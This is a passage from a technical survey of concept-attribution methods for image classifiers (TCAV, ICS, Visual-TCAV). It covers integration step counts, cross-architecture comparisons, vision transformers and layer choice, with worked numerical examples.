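Even the worst figure, 0.0019, is well below the changes in score from switching the baseline, which were at least 0.009. The order of the images also barely changes. At 20 steps, the mean rank correlation with the reference is at least 0.998 in every network. Using 50 steps instead of 300 cuts the running time by more than half in ResNet50V2 and by over three quarters in the other two networks, so 300 steps seem unnecessary for these scores.

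Layer depth makes little difference to the error. With the three networks pooled, the errors at 20 steps are 0.0008, 0.0009, 0.0007, 0.0011, 0.0006, 0.0007 and 0.0008 for the seven layers, from earliest to deepest. At 50 steps they are between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and at 200 steps they all round to zero.

VGG16 is probably worse because its last convolutional layer is followed by a max-pooling layer and two further layers with ReLUs, each of which can cause jumps in the gradient. In the standard InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2, only averaging and a weighted sum separate the final feature maps from the logits. Both operations are linear, so one interval is enough for those models.

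This explanation is an inference, and De Santis and colleagues' figures show that it is incomplete. VGG16's average error of 0.0019 over seven layers totals about 0.0133. In the deepest layer the average over the three networks is 0.0008, so VGG16's own error there is at most 0.0024, even if the other two networks have none. That leaves at least 0.0109 for its six earlier layers, an average of about 0.0018 each. The extra error is therefore spread through the network. The final ReLU layers may still contribute, since every path from an earlier layer passes through them. But paths from the earlier layers pass through nonlinear operations in all three networks, and the networks differ in many other ways. Errors broken down by both network and layer would help, as would a rerun of VGG16 with a linear ending.

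The rescaling in Visual-TCAV also hides some numerical error, just as it hides part of the baseline's effect. If the later layers depend on the activations only through one weighted sum, as in the sigmoid example, using too few steps multiplies every attribution by the same wrong factor, such as 2.50, and the rescaling cancels that factor.

The zero baseline may also reduce the number of steps needed. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that some networks without biases need only a single gradient. In a ReLU network without biases, moving along a path from zero scales all the activations up together, so no ReLU switches. Real networks have biases, but if these are small compared with the activations, most of the switching should happen early on the path. A different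 baseline could need more steps, but De Santis and colleagues did not vary the baseline and the number of steps together.

Agreement with the 300-step score shows that the sum has converged, not that the score is faithful. More steps can't correct a misleading CAV.

### Checking the total

The completeness check needs no 300-step reference, because the analyst can get the correct total from two runs of the network. The relative gap is

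$$\text{gap}=\frac{\left|\sum_i \widetilde{\text{IG}}_i-\big(F(x)-F(x')\big)\right|}{\left|F(x)-F(x')\right|}$$

where $\widetilde{\text{IG}}_i$ is the approximate attribution. In the sigmoid example the gap is 150% with two intervals, 32% with four and 0.2% with ten. Swain and Singhi's figures for InceptionV3 are gaps of this kind: 71% with 16 steps, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 7% with 128.

Those numbers are hard to compare with the Visual-TCAV errors. Swain and Singhi's path starts at a black image and runs through the whole network, whereas Visual-TCAV starts from feature maps in the later layers. Their gap also measures the error in the total, which Visual-TCAV's rescaling removes. An analyst therefore has to run the check on the raw attributions, because rescaled attributions add up to the required total however few steps the analyst used.

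A large gap proves numerical error, but a small one is weaker evidence of accuracy. If one channel's attribution is 0.3 too high and another's is 0.3 too low, the errors cancel in the total. The gap is therefore only a lower bound on the true error, as Swain and Singhi point out. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose the number of steps by the completeness check, as Sundararajan and colleagues advise, and compared the resulting attributions with exact IG. The attributions were still off by 25%, 24% and 45% on average in the three networks. Such errors are a problem for concept scores, which depend on particular channels or directions and not on the total.

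The relative gap is also unreliable when the two outputs are nearly equal, because its denominator is then close to zero. This happened for a vertical bar with a white-image baseline. The absolute difference is more useful in such cases.

A more direct test for a concept score is to double the number of intervals and see whether the score changes. With the trapezoidal rule, the second run can reuse the earlier evaluations, since the new points include all the old ones. In the sigmoid example, two intervals give 2.50, four give 1.32 and eight give 1.01. Two runs could still agree by chance (Sotoudeh and Thakur found images where 5 samples happened to be very accurate but 4 or 6 were not), so a third run is worthwhile.

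### Why probabilities can need more steps

ICS explains probabilities, so its path can have sharp bends even where the logit has none. In a two-class network with logit $z$ and probability $p=\sigma(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla p=\sigma'(z)\,\nabla z$$

The factor $\sigma'(z)$ is 0.25 when the predicted probability is 0.5 and close to zero when the probability is near 0 or 1. It therefore peaks partway along a path that runs from one of these extremes to the other, and the peak takes up a smaller share of the path when the total change in the logit is larger. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) applies IG to logits to avoid the sigmoid's saturation.

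How much the number of steps matters depends on the baseline. The probability rises gently from the entropy-maximising point to a picture with a logit of 3, and a single interval gives a total of 0.443, compared with the exact 0.453. In the earlier example of a concept-removing baseline, with $\lambda=100$ and a CAV at 75°, nearly all the change in probability happens close to the picture. Five intervals give an ICS of 0.59 and ten give 0.94, compared with the exact 0.953. This integral doesn't need to be approximated, because ICS has an exact formula with this baseline. Schrouff and colleagues used such closed forms to save time and debug their code.

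For other baselines, their supplement is inconsistent about the number of steps, with a sum of 100 values in one place and "we used 50" in another. Unlike De Santis and colleagues, they don't compare scores at different step counts, so it is unclear whether either number is enough for ICS. They note that the gradients can be computed in parallel, but that the intermediate activations may not all fit in memory for large networks, where a single layer can have hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

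### Getting more from each step

Schrouff and colleagues suggest Gaussian or Bayesian quadrature, which can reach the same accuracy with far fewer points if the gradient changes smoothly enough. Gaussian quadrature chooses both the positions and the weights of its points, and $m$ points integrate any polynomial of degree up to $2m-1$ exactly. But a low-degree polynomial describes a narrow peak poorly. On the sigmoid example, five Gaussian points give 1.47 and five trapezoidal points give 1.32. With eleven points, the estimates are 1.02 and 1.002, respectively.

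Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the network. Their model for graph data replaces each ReLU with a quadratic function, so every block at most doubles the degree of the polynomial. With $L$ blocks, the logit has degree at most $2^L$, its gradient has degree at most $2^L-1$, and $2^{L-1}$ Gaussian points give the exact integral. Three blocks need only four points. The guarantee covers logits but not probabilities, because softmax isn't a polynomial. An analyst also can't use it to explain an existing image classifier without training a new network. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) makes a milder change by smoothing the bends in the ReLUs, which also reduces the number of points required.

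If the network can't be changed, the analyst can move the points instead. Swain and Singhi measured where the gradients change fastest on 200 images and put more points there. On the path from a black image, this was about a tenth of the way along, where the picture becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. The new positions cut the gap from 71% to 40% with 16 steps, but made almost no difference with 128. The midpoint rule, which takes the gradient in the middle of each interval, needs less computation. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) adopts it because its error shrinks with the square of the number of steps without extra computation, although that rate assumes a smooth gradient.

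Some paths need far more steps than others, so a fixed number wastes computation on some paths or is too low for others. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation network. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies IG to language models, used 512 points for each of 123 baselines and 2,048 for each of the other five. That is about 28% of the points needed to use 2,048 for every baseline. The paper includes no run with 2,048 points throughout, so the loss of accuracy, if any, is unknown.

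## Does a concept get the same score in a different architecture?

Suppose "stripes" scores 0.6 for zebra in one network and 0.3 in another. The second network may depend less on stripes and more on the animal's shape. Or both may depend on stripes equally, and the scores differ because of an irrelevant detail in how each network stores them. The scores fit either explanation, so an analyst needs separate evidence of what each network uses.

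De Santis and colleagues trained a small network to classify cucumbers, taxis and zebras five times, each time with letter tags on a different share of the training pictures, from 0% to 100%. Every tag in the test pictures was wrong, with cucumbers carrying the taxi's "T". As the share of tagged training pictures rose, the networks misclassified more of the cucumbers, mostly as taxis. Visual-TCAV's scores matched this shift, falling for "cucumber" and rising for the "T" tag. In the networks trained with tags, TCAV gave high scores to both the objects and the tags, even though their relative importance had clearly changed.

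Those five networks had identical layers, which made them easy to compare. Different architectures don't offer that.

### Layers have no exact counterparts

The last convolutional layer produces 512 feature maps in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet50. A pooled CAV for stripes therefore has 512 entries in one network and 2,048 in the other, so the angle between them is undefined. Equal sizes would not help much, because training starts from random weights, and channel 7 in one network has no particular relation to channel 7 in another.

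Two networks that give identical outputs can get different concept scores if they store their activations at different scales. Halving all the values in one channel of a ReLU network and doubling the weights applied to them leaves its output unchanged for every picture. Suppose the zebra logit has a gradient of (1, −1) in a two-channel layer and a linear classifier gives the CAV (1, 0.5). The sensitivity is their dot product, $1-0.5=0.5$. If a second network stores channel 2 at half the size, its gradient is (1, −2). A classifier fitted without a penalty on large weights doubles its weight for that channel, so the CAV becomes (1, 1) and the sensitivity is $1-2=-1$. Scaling the CAVs to length 1 would not change these signs. If the gradient is the same for every zebra picture, the TCAV score falls from 1 to 0.

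The difference of means avoids this reversal. If it is (2, 1) in the original network, it becomes (2, 0.5) in the rescaled one, and the sensitivity is 1 in both. The sensitivity's sign stays the same under any reversible linear recoding of the layer, because the change in the CAV cancels the change in the gradient.

Visual-TCAV uses the difference of means, but its scores still depend on channel scale because it turns the size of each CAV entry into a channel weight. In the invented zebra layer from earlier, halving channel 2 would lower the score for stripes from 0.60 to about 0.55 if the bounds of the concept map stayed the same, even though IG's attributions would not change. Real architectures differ in far more than channel scale, so we should expect some disagreement between their scores even if they use a concept in the same way.

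### Zebras in four networks

Schrouff and colleagues scored concepts for the class "zebra" in EfficientNet-B3, ResNet50, Inception-v1 and MobileNet-V2, all trained on ImageNet. They used 100 zebra photographs and a white-image baseline. In all four networks, the concept "zebras" scored highest, followed by "striped" and then "horse", with both TCAV and ICS. The pattern of scores across layers differed between networks, but the paper shows these patterns only in plots, so it's hard to say how large the differences are.

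The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. "Zebras" is a sanity check, since its example pictures show the class itself, so the only informative result is that stripes scored higher than horses. If a coin toss decided that order in each network, all four would still agree one time in eight. The four results are also not independent, because the networks learned from the same photographs and the analysts used the same concept pictures. A flaw in the striped pictures, such as unusually high contrast, could bias all four scores in the same direction.

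The order also depends on which zebra photographs are in the set. In three examples hand-picked by Schrouff and colleagues, "striped" scored higher and "horse" lower as the camera moved closer to the animal. A fair comparison of architectures therefore has to use the same photographs for each network. Keeping only the images that each network classifies correctly, as the BAM test does, can result in different photographs for each network when they make different mistakes. The pre-trained ResNet50 had an ImageNet accuracy of 74.9%, compared with 81.6% for EfficientNet-B3.

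The scores of less relevant concepts are harder to compare. In the last layer of EfficientNet-B3, TCAV gave "zigzagged" a score of 0.0002 and "dotted" 0.176, which would usually mean that both concepts make a zebra prediction less likely. But the ICS scores for both overlapped with those of shuffled CAVs, so they give no evidence that the network uses either concept. Since the TCAV scores of irrelevant concepts also vary widely within one network, ranking architectures by how much they use "dotted" would mostly reflect noise.

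BAM gives better evidence that ICS works in more than one architecture, because we know which network should give a concept the higher score. Schrouff and colleagues found that concepts scored higher in the network that needed them, in the last layer of both EfficientNet-B3 and ResNet50. This shows that ICS can get the direction of the difference right in both architectures, but not that a score of 0.3 means the same amount of reliance in each.

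### Visual-TCAV in three networks

De Santis and colleagues computed global scores in ResNet50V2, InceptionV3 and VGG16, using the last seven layers of each and 200 images per class. If a concept appears in only some pictures of a class, they used only those pictures, for example scoring "pews" on church interiors and "steeple" on exteriors. The score therefore measures how much a concept matters when it is present, not how often it occurs.

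Concepts that are nearly part of a class's definition, such as "striped" for zebra and "spotted" for dalmatian, scored highly. A concept's score was usually highest in the final layer, but "dimples" and "spherical" for golf balls sometimes scored higher in earlier layers. De Santis and colleagues report that this depended on the architecture as well as the concept. An analyst who looked only at the final layer could therefore wrongly conclude that one network uses dimples less than another, when the concept's score in that network peaks in an earlier layer.

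Counting layers from the end doesn't align the networks. Seven layers are more than half of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers but a small fraction of the roughly 50 in ResNet50V2, so the third layer from the end may be at a different stage of processing in each network. Averages over the last seven layers have the same problem.

The size of the score is also hard to compare across architectures, because Visual-TCAV divides the channel weights by the largest one. Suppose four channels in a layer each hold a quarter of the attribution for zebra, and stripes cover the whole picture. If the pooled CAV is (4, 4, 4, 4), every channel gets a weight of 1 and stripes score 1. If it is (4, 1, 1, 1), three of the channels get a weight of 0.25 and the score is 0.44. A network that spreads a concept evenly over many channels can therefore get a higher score than one that concentrates it in a few, even with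 identical attributions.

### Deleting a concept from the activations

To check their scores, De Santis and colleagues removed concepts from the last layer and measured how far the class's logit fell. They tested 49 concept-class pairs, with 200 images per pair. The pairs came from the three ImageNet networks and a ResNet50V2 trained to classify gender on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.

The test begins by measuring how much of the concept there is at each location. If $F_{ij}$ is the list of channel activations at location $(i,j)$ and $c$ is the pooled CAV, the amount is

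$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{F_{ij}\cdot c}{\lVert c\rVert^2}$$

Ordinary pictures also contain a little of most concepts, so the method computes the average amount $\beta$ over random images and removes only the excess:

$$D_{ij}=\text{ReLU}(\alpha_{ij}-\beta)\,c$$

In the invented zebra layer, the pooled CAV is (4, 2, −1) and the flank's activation is (3, 1, 1), so $\alpha=13/21=0.62$. If $\beta$ is 0.12, the excess is 0.50 and the method subtracts (2, 1, −0.5), leaving (1, 0, 1.5). The grass has an $\alpha$ of 0.10, which is below $\beta$, so its activation doesn't change. Channel 3 rises from 1 to 1.5 on the flank because its CAV entry is negative. The concept attribution ignores negative entries, so the deletion test doesn't remove exactly what the score measures.

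De Santis and colleagues delete the concept in ten equal steps and use the later layers to compute the logit after each one. They then average the logit over the path. A lower average means deleting the concept reduced the logit more. They also run the path in reverse and average how far the logit has recovered, but this adds no new evidence because the activations are the same in the opposite order.

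The table gives the average recovery for the concepts that Visual-TCAV ranked first, second and third for their class. The last column is the average rank correlation between a concept's rank and the average logit during its deletion.

| Network | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2, ImageNet | 4.23 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| InceptionV3, ImageNet | 2.16 | 1.12 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
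| VGG16, ImageNet | 1.50 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50V2, CelebA | 2.23 | −0.07 | – | 1.00 |

The raw figures aren't comparable between networks because some networks produce larger logits. If the logit falls in a straight line, the full drop is twice the average recovery, which allows a rough correction. On that assumption, deleting the top concept removes about 46% of the logit in ResNet50V2, 33% in InceptionV3 and 27% in VGG16. These differences could come from the architectures or from how much the top concept matters in each class.

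A correlation of 1.00 is weaker evidence of agreement when there are so few concepts. Three concepts can appear in only six orders, so a random ranking would get a correlation of 1 for one class in six. Swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.5, and reversing the order lowers it to −1. InceptionV3's average of 0.75 could therefore mean that half the classes had one such swap, or that one class in eight was reversed. With two concepts, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. The gender classifier has just two classes, so random rankings would get a correlation of 1 for both at least a quarter of the time.

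Ranking the concepts correctly in several classes is unlikely to be luck. With four classes of three concepts each, the chance of random rankings all being correct would be 1 in 1,296. But ranking concepts is fairly easy when their effects are as far apart as 4.23, 0.49 and 0.02, and a correct ranking doesn't show that the scores are the right size. Deleting the gender classifier's second-ranked concepts also raised the logit slightly on average (the −0.07), an effect Visual-TCAV can't express because its scores can't be negative.

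The score and the deletion test should agree in ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3 because everything after their last layer is linear. Each channel therefore has a fixed weight for the class, and both measures multiply that weight by the channel's CAV entry. VGG16 isn't linear there, so its perfect correlation is more informative, and it's odd that InceptionV3 had a lower correlation. A rerun in earlier layers would be a harder test because more of the network lies between the concept and the logit.

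### Concepts that an algorithm finds

In all these comparisons, a person chose the concepts in advance. An algorithm can instead look for the concepts that each network has learned, but it may not find the same ones in every network.

*Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten ImageNet classes in VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3. The method groups similar feature maps and crops the part of each photograph where a group is most active. It then applies non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each crop as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Each pattern becomes a concept, represented by the 50 crops that match it best. The method tries different numbers of patterns and keeps the number whose crops have the most similar activations on average, measured by cosine similarity.

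The method then drops concepts whose crops have an average similarity below 0.5 and can merge pairs whose CAVs have a similarity above 0.85. Between 4 and 12 concepts remained per class, and both their number and their coherence varied with the network. The differences in number are only weak evidence that one architecture learns more concepts than another, because the cutoffs are the same for all three networks but cosine similarities may be higher in one network's activations than in another's. A network with higher similarities would have fewer concepts dropped as noise and more merged. Bianchi and colleagues chose the cutoffs by inspecting the results and list this as a limitation.

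The crops make sense to people. In a matching game with 216 participants, players averaged 95% on these concepts, compared with 69% on concepts from an earlier method, CRAFT. But the game didn't test whether a concept from VGG16 was present in ResNet50. The concepts have names such as "traffic light 1", and the number has no meaning outside the network it came from.

### Matching concepts between networks

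CAVs from two networks can't be compared directly, so researchers compare how the concepts respond to the same pictures. In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) did this for three object detectors, networks that find and label objects in a scene. They used YOLOv5s, SSD with a VGG backbone, and Faster R-CNN with a MobileNetV3 backbone, all trained on the COCO dataset of everyday scenes.

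For concepts found by an algorithm, they marked where each concept was active in every test picture and compared the marked areas. If $M_A$ and $M_B$ are the areas for a concept in network A and one in network B, the match is

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area shared by } M_A \text{ and } M_B}{\text{area covered by either}}$$

averaged over the pictures. On CelebA's photographs of faces, they extracted five concepts per layer and found layers in which every concept had one clear partner in the other networks. The concepts were hair, upper face, lower face, neck and background. On COCO's more varied scenes they extracted ten, and some had no partner or no clear meaning. They could still identify legs, heads and background in all three networks.

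The one-to-one result describes the best case, because Mikriukov and colleagues inspected the layers and chose those that matched best. In less well-matched layers, a concept could have several counterparts or none. Overlap can also mislead when two concepts always appear in the same place. For example, "stripes" in one network and "zebra's flank" in another would cover nearly the same pixels.

For concepts that the analyst supplies, the researchers compared how pairs of layers rank the same 200 pictures. In each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the CAV and each picture's activation, then correlated the two lists of similarities. A high correlation means that the same pictures score high for the concept in both layers, even if the layers have different numbers of channels. Similarity was generally highest between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each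 network. MobileNetV3 was an exception, with similar information in two separate regions, near its start and near its middle. The example pictures for the body-part concepts came from patches that YOLOv5s had responded to, which could make the other networks look less similar than they are.

Relative depth is therefore a better guide than counting layers from the end, but it is only approximate. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023), a companion paper by the same group, found that the most stable CAVs from each of six networks were about equally stable but came from different relative depths.

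Two networks can represent a concept in similar ways even if it matters more to one than to the other. In Schrouff and colleagues' two networks for coloured bars, the colour CAVs were equally good, so matching would probably pair them, but only one network uses colour. An analyst can use matching to choose which directions to compare, but then needs the gradients to check whether each network uses them.

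More recent methods learn a common set of concepts from the start. They use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. If $A$ holds a network's activations for many pictures, the encoder produces concept amounts $Z$, and the dictionary $D$ has to rebuild the activations from them:

$$A\approx ZD$$

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one set of concept amounts for several vision networks, each with its own encoder and dictionary. Each training step picks one network at random, encodes its activations as concept amounts, and uses those amounts to predict the activations of all the networks. Each concept then has a direction in every network's layer, and these directions share the same concept amount.

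*SPARC* (2025) criticises choosing the encoder at random because this can make training unstable and lead to concepts that some networks learn better than others. Its shared dimensions cover DINO, an image model that learns without labels, and CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, as well as text. If uneven learning left the shared dictionary describing stripes well in DINO but poorly in CLIP, a low score for stripes in CLIP could be due to the dictionary rather than to CLIP itself.

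A shared dictionary also builds in some of the agreement that the analyst wants to test, because its training rewards concepts that can be read from one network and rebuilt in all the others. The dictionary is therefore worse at capturing a concept that only one network has learned, and that concept may explain why the networks behave differently.

### Vision transformers

CNNs, the convolutional networks in most of these studies, build each value of a feature map from a neighbourhood in the layer below. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. A step called self-attention then adds information from other tokens to each one:

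$$t_i' = t_i+\sum_j a_{ij}\,V t_j$$

Here $t_i$ is the token of patch $i$, $a_{ij}$ is its attention weight on patch $j$, and $V$ is a matrix that selects what to pass on. Patches $i$ and $j$ can be at opposite ends of the picture.

This mixing makes a concept map harder to trust. Suppose the flank's token has a "stripe" value of 10 and a grass token has 0. If the grass token attends to the flank with a weight of 0.4 and $V$ passes the stripe value on unchanged, the grass token now has a stripe value of 4. With bounds of 0 and 10, Visual-TCAV's map would show 0.4 on the grass, where there are no stripes. De Santis and colleagues expect this kind of problem and leave an evaluation on transformers to future work. TCAV and ICS don't use a map, so the displacement should affect them less.

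Some transformers, including the widely used ViT-B/16, predict the class from a separate class token. After the last self-attention step, the patch tokens no longer influence the logit, so their gradients are zero and IG would give them no attribution. The analyst has to choose an earlier layer or find a CAV for the class token. Bianchi and colleagues' method currently works only on feature maps, and its matrix factorisation requires non-negative activations, but transformer tokens contain negative values.

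Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, measured how well pixel attributions carry over between architectures. They ran 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformers or transformer hybrids, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One measure is whether the attribution's highest point falls inside a box around the object. A random point would do so about 60% of the time, because the objects are large. For some methods, they also computed a stricter measure, the share of total attribution that falls on the object itself. A random map scores 18%.

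| Network | IG: peak inside the box | Grad-CAM: peak inside the box | Grad-CAM: share on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

Grad-CAM localises concepts nearly as well in ViT-B/16, where every patch can attend to every other, as in ResNet-50. It fails in EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation. Attention therefore doesn't always prevent good localisation. Nishankar and colleagues found that the final features of an EfficientViT were spread much more evenly over the picture than those of Swin-B, which is consistent with the features having been blurred by mixing across the picture. IG shows almost the opposite pattern, scoring close to chance in three of the transformers and well in EfficientViT-B2.

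Rankings of the methods transferred poorly between networks. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, and it was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. The networks also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so architecture may not be the only cause. An explanation that highlights the object may still be unfaithful, since the network may rely on the background.

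Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found a related problem among CNNs. They trained three networks on chest X-rays and compared each network's saliency maps before and after fine-tuning. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so corrected mistakes couldn't explain the changes. The figures are the average overlap between the two maps, where 1 means no change.

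| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with the other method. ResNet50V2 comes last with both, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the change when they call it a complete reversal. Their main point still holds, because someone who had used only LayerCAM would not have seen that InceptionV3's apparent stability depends on the method. A low overlap is not necessarily a fault, because fine-tuning may have changed what the network uses.

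Neither of these 2026 studies tested concept scores, so their figures can't be applied to TCAV, ICS or Visual-TCAV. IG on pixels runs through the whole network, while IG for a concept starts at an inner layer and may avoid problems that arise in earlier layers. BAM would be a good benchmark for testing this directly, because its known answer is the same for a CNN and a transformer.

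## Why does the choice of layer matter?

In a network that recognises birds, the measured importance of "bird" can be near zero in one layer and high a few blocks later, even though the evidence for a bird must pass through every stage. Depth changes both how the network represents a concept and the number of dimensions in which the analyst has to find the CAV, and the two effects are hard to separate.

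### What early and late layers hold

A value in an early feature map depends on a small patch of the picture, so early layers mostly respond to local patterns such as edges and colours. Values in later layers depend on larger areas and combine many earlier patterns. *Explaining Explainability* illustrates the difference with DeepDream, which starts from a noise image and alters it to strengthen a chosen response, in this case the match with a CAV. The CAVs for "car" in a ResNet-50 all came from the same example pictures, but those from earlier layers produced box-like shapes and those from later layers produced recognisable sections of cars.

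Linear classifiers also tend to recognise concepts more accurately in later layers, but in a network trained to detect melanoma, accuracy for "dark borders" and "dark corners" fell with depth, probably because later layers keep less information about position. *CE-FAM* (2025), a method that explains predictions by combining feature maps, gets accurate results for objects from the final layer alone, and its developers infer that information about objects is concentrated there. They did not test earlier layers, so the result shows only that the final layer holds enough information.

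High accuracy is also an imperfect guide to layer choice because a layer may only carry forward a concept that the network computed much earlier. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), a study of language models, makes this point and therefore selects the layer where the classifier's average score on concept examples rises most steeply. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) instead tracks how a concept's direction turns from layer to layer in a transformer and selects the layer where it settles. The two rules can select different layers, since a direction may keep turning after the score's steepest rise. The second rule also needs layers of equal size, which most convolutional networks have only within a stage.

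### The BAM networks, layer by layer

Schrouff and colleagues computed the MCS at four depths of ResNet50, using ICS with the concept-removing baseline and $\lambda=100$. The layers conv3, conv4 and conv5 are the outputs of three successive ResNet50 stages.

| Concept | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Bird | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
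| Dog | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Bamboo forest | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Bedroom | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Bowling alley | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The MCS for "bird" drops from conv3 to conv4, but this is probably noise because the 95% intervals overlap (0.01 to 0.21 and −0.07 to 0.19) and no other concept shows a drop.

Scenes become detectable in earlier layers than objects. In conv4, the intervals for all three scenes are above zero, while those for all three objects include zero. CAVs from shallow layers were also good at identifying scenes but couldn't identify objects. This makes sense because a bedroom fills the whole picture, whereas a pasted dog covers a small part of the picture and can be anywhere in it.

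Whatever the later layers use to recognise a bird has to pass through conv3, so the low scores there don't mean that the object network has no information about birds at that layer. Either the CAV missed the relevant direction or no single direction at that depth corresponds to "bird". The shallow layers had also kept their ImageNet weights, so they were not trained to separate BAM's objects from its scenes.

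The fixed $\lambda$ may explain some of the increase with depth, but not all of it, because the MCS for "bird" also rises with a black-image baseline, from 0.00 in conv4 to 0.06 in conv5 and 0.15 in the last layer. However, the last layer may be an unusually easy case. Schrouff and colleagues describe it as the output just before the softmax. If that means the ten class scores, a CAV for "dog" should point largely along the "dog" score, which would make a high MCS unsurprising.

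With the sign-based TCAV score, for which the ideal MCS is 0.5, going deeper doesn't help. These are the medians and intervals for an object and a scene:

| Layer | Bird | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| conv3 | 0.15 (−0.26 to 0.47) | 0.55 (0.32 to 0.69) |
| conv4 | 0.70 (−0.02 to 0.96) | 0.42 (0.17 to 0.75) |
| conv5 | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.85 (0.00 to 1.00) |
| Last layer | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |

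For "bedroom", the shallowest layer comes closest to the ideal, and the last layer is consistently wrong. TCAV scores move towards 0 or 1 near the output, where the gradient varies less between pictures, so *Explaining Explainability* leaves out ResNet-50's final convolutional layer. The best layer for ICS can therefore be one of the worst for TCAV.

### More dimensions than pictures

To train a CAV on a convolutional layer, Kim and colleagues flatten its feature maps into one list, with an entry for every channel at every location. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,352 entries for ResNet50's last convolutional layer and up to 1,049,600 for layers of the vision transformer EVA-02-L/14. Earlier stages of ResNet50 are larger, because each stage halves the height and width of the maps but only doubles the number of channels. With the usual input size, conv4 has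 about 200,000 activations and conv3 about 400,000. Schmalwasser and colleagues used 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones for each CAV.

With so many more dimensions than pictures, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even with shuffled labels. Many boundaries do so equally well, and a new sample of pictures can produce a very different one.

The difference of means has a similar problem, and a simple model shows how severe it can be. Suppose the concept shifts the average activation by a distance $s$ along its true direction $v$. Each of the $d$ activations also varies between pictures with variance $\tau^2$, and each set contains $n$ pictures. The estimated CAV $\hat v$ then combines the true shift, with squared length $s^2$, and sampling noise with a squared length of about $2d\tau^2/n$. Only the shift reliably points along $v$, so

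$$\cos^2(\hat v,v)\approx\frac{s^2}{s^2+2d\tau^2/n}$$

With $s=2\tau$ and 60 pictures per set, the squared cosine is 0.91 for 12 dimensions, 0.09 for 1,200 and 0.0012 for 100,352. In the last case, the CAV is about 88° from the true direction, and two CAVs from separate samples would be nearly perpendicular to each other. Real CAVs can be more accurate than this because a concept that changes thousands of activations produces a larger shift $s$, but the noise still grows with the number of dimensions.

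How much this affects ICS depends on the baseline. Suppose the CAV's squared cosine with its true direction is 0.01. In the last layer of a two-class network, the score with the entropy-maximising point as baseline is about 1% of its proper size. With a concept-removing baseline, the change in the logit depends on the cosine itself, so it is about 10% of its proper size, and a large $\lambda$ can compensate for the reduction. This may help explain why the two baselines gave such different results for "backpack" in conv5.

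Schrouff and colleagues tested the idea on BARS by cutting the number of training pictures per dimension, $n/d$, from 30 to 0.1. The MCS fell from 45% to 15%. This drop fits their explanation, but two points aren't enough to establish how the score depends on the ratio. Real networks also have ratios far below the tested range. For example, 120 pictures in a layer with 100,352 dimensions give a ratio of about 0.0012. Schrouff and colleagues found that ICS could fall below 0.1% in larger models with few concept pictures.

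They tried to improve the ratio with data augmentation, adding flipped copies of the training pictures and copies with altered contrast, brightness, hue and saturation. With the concept-removing baseline, augmentation raised the MCS in most layers, especially the deeper ones. With the black image, it helped only marginally, and the sign-based score did not improve consistently. Penalising large or numerous weights in the classifier did not increase ICS either.

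The weak result for the black image suggests that dimensionality isn't the only problem. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that projecting IG onto the CAV also works less well with some baselines. Augmentation is an imperfect test, because a flipped photograph of a zebra shows the same animal against the same background and so adds less information than a new photograph would.

Another remedy is to use fewer dimensions. Visual-TCAV averages its CAV over all locations, which reduces 100,352 entries to 2,048 and gives 49 times as many pictures per dimension. However, the averaged CAV can no longer represent a concept that depends on position, such as "dark corners". Wenkmann and Garreau recommend choosing the number of random pictures separately for each layer, since a number that gives a stable CAV in one layer may be too small in another.

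### Can two layers share a concept?

Even with unlimited pictures, CAVs from two layers might not mean the same thing. *Explaining Explainability* defines a strict test. Let $f$ be the function that turns the activation $a$ of an earlier layer into the activation of a later one. CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ in these layers are consistent if, for every possible activation,

$$f(a+v_1)=f(a)+v_2$$

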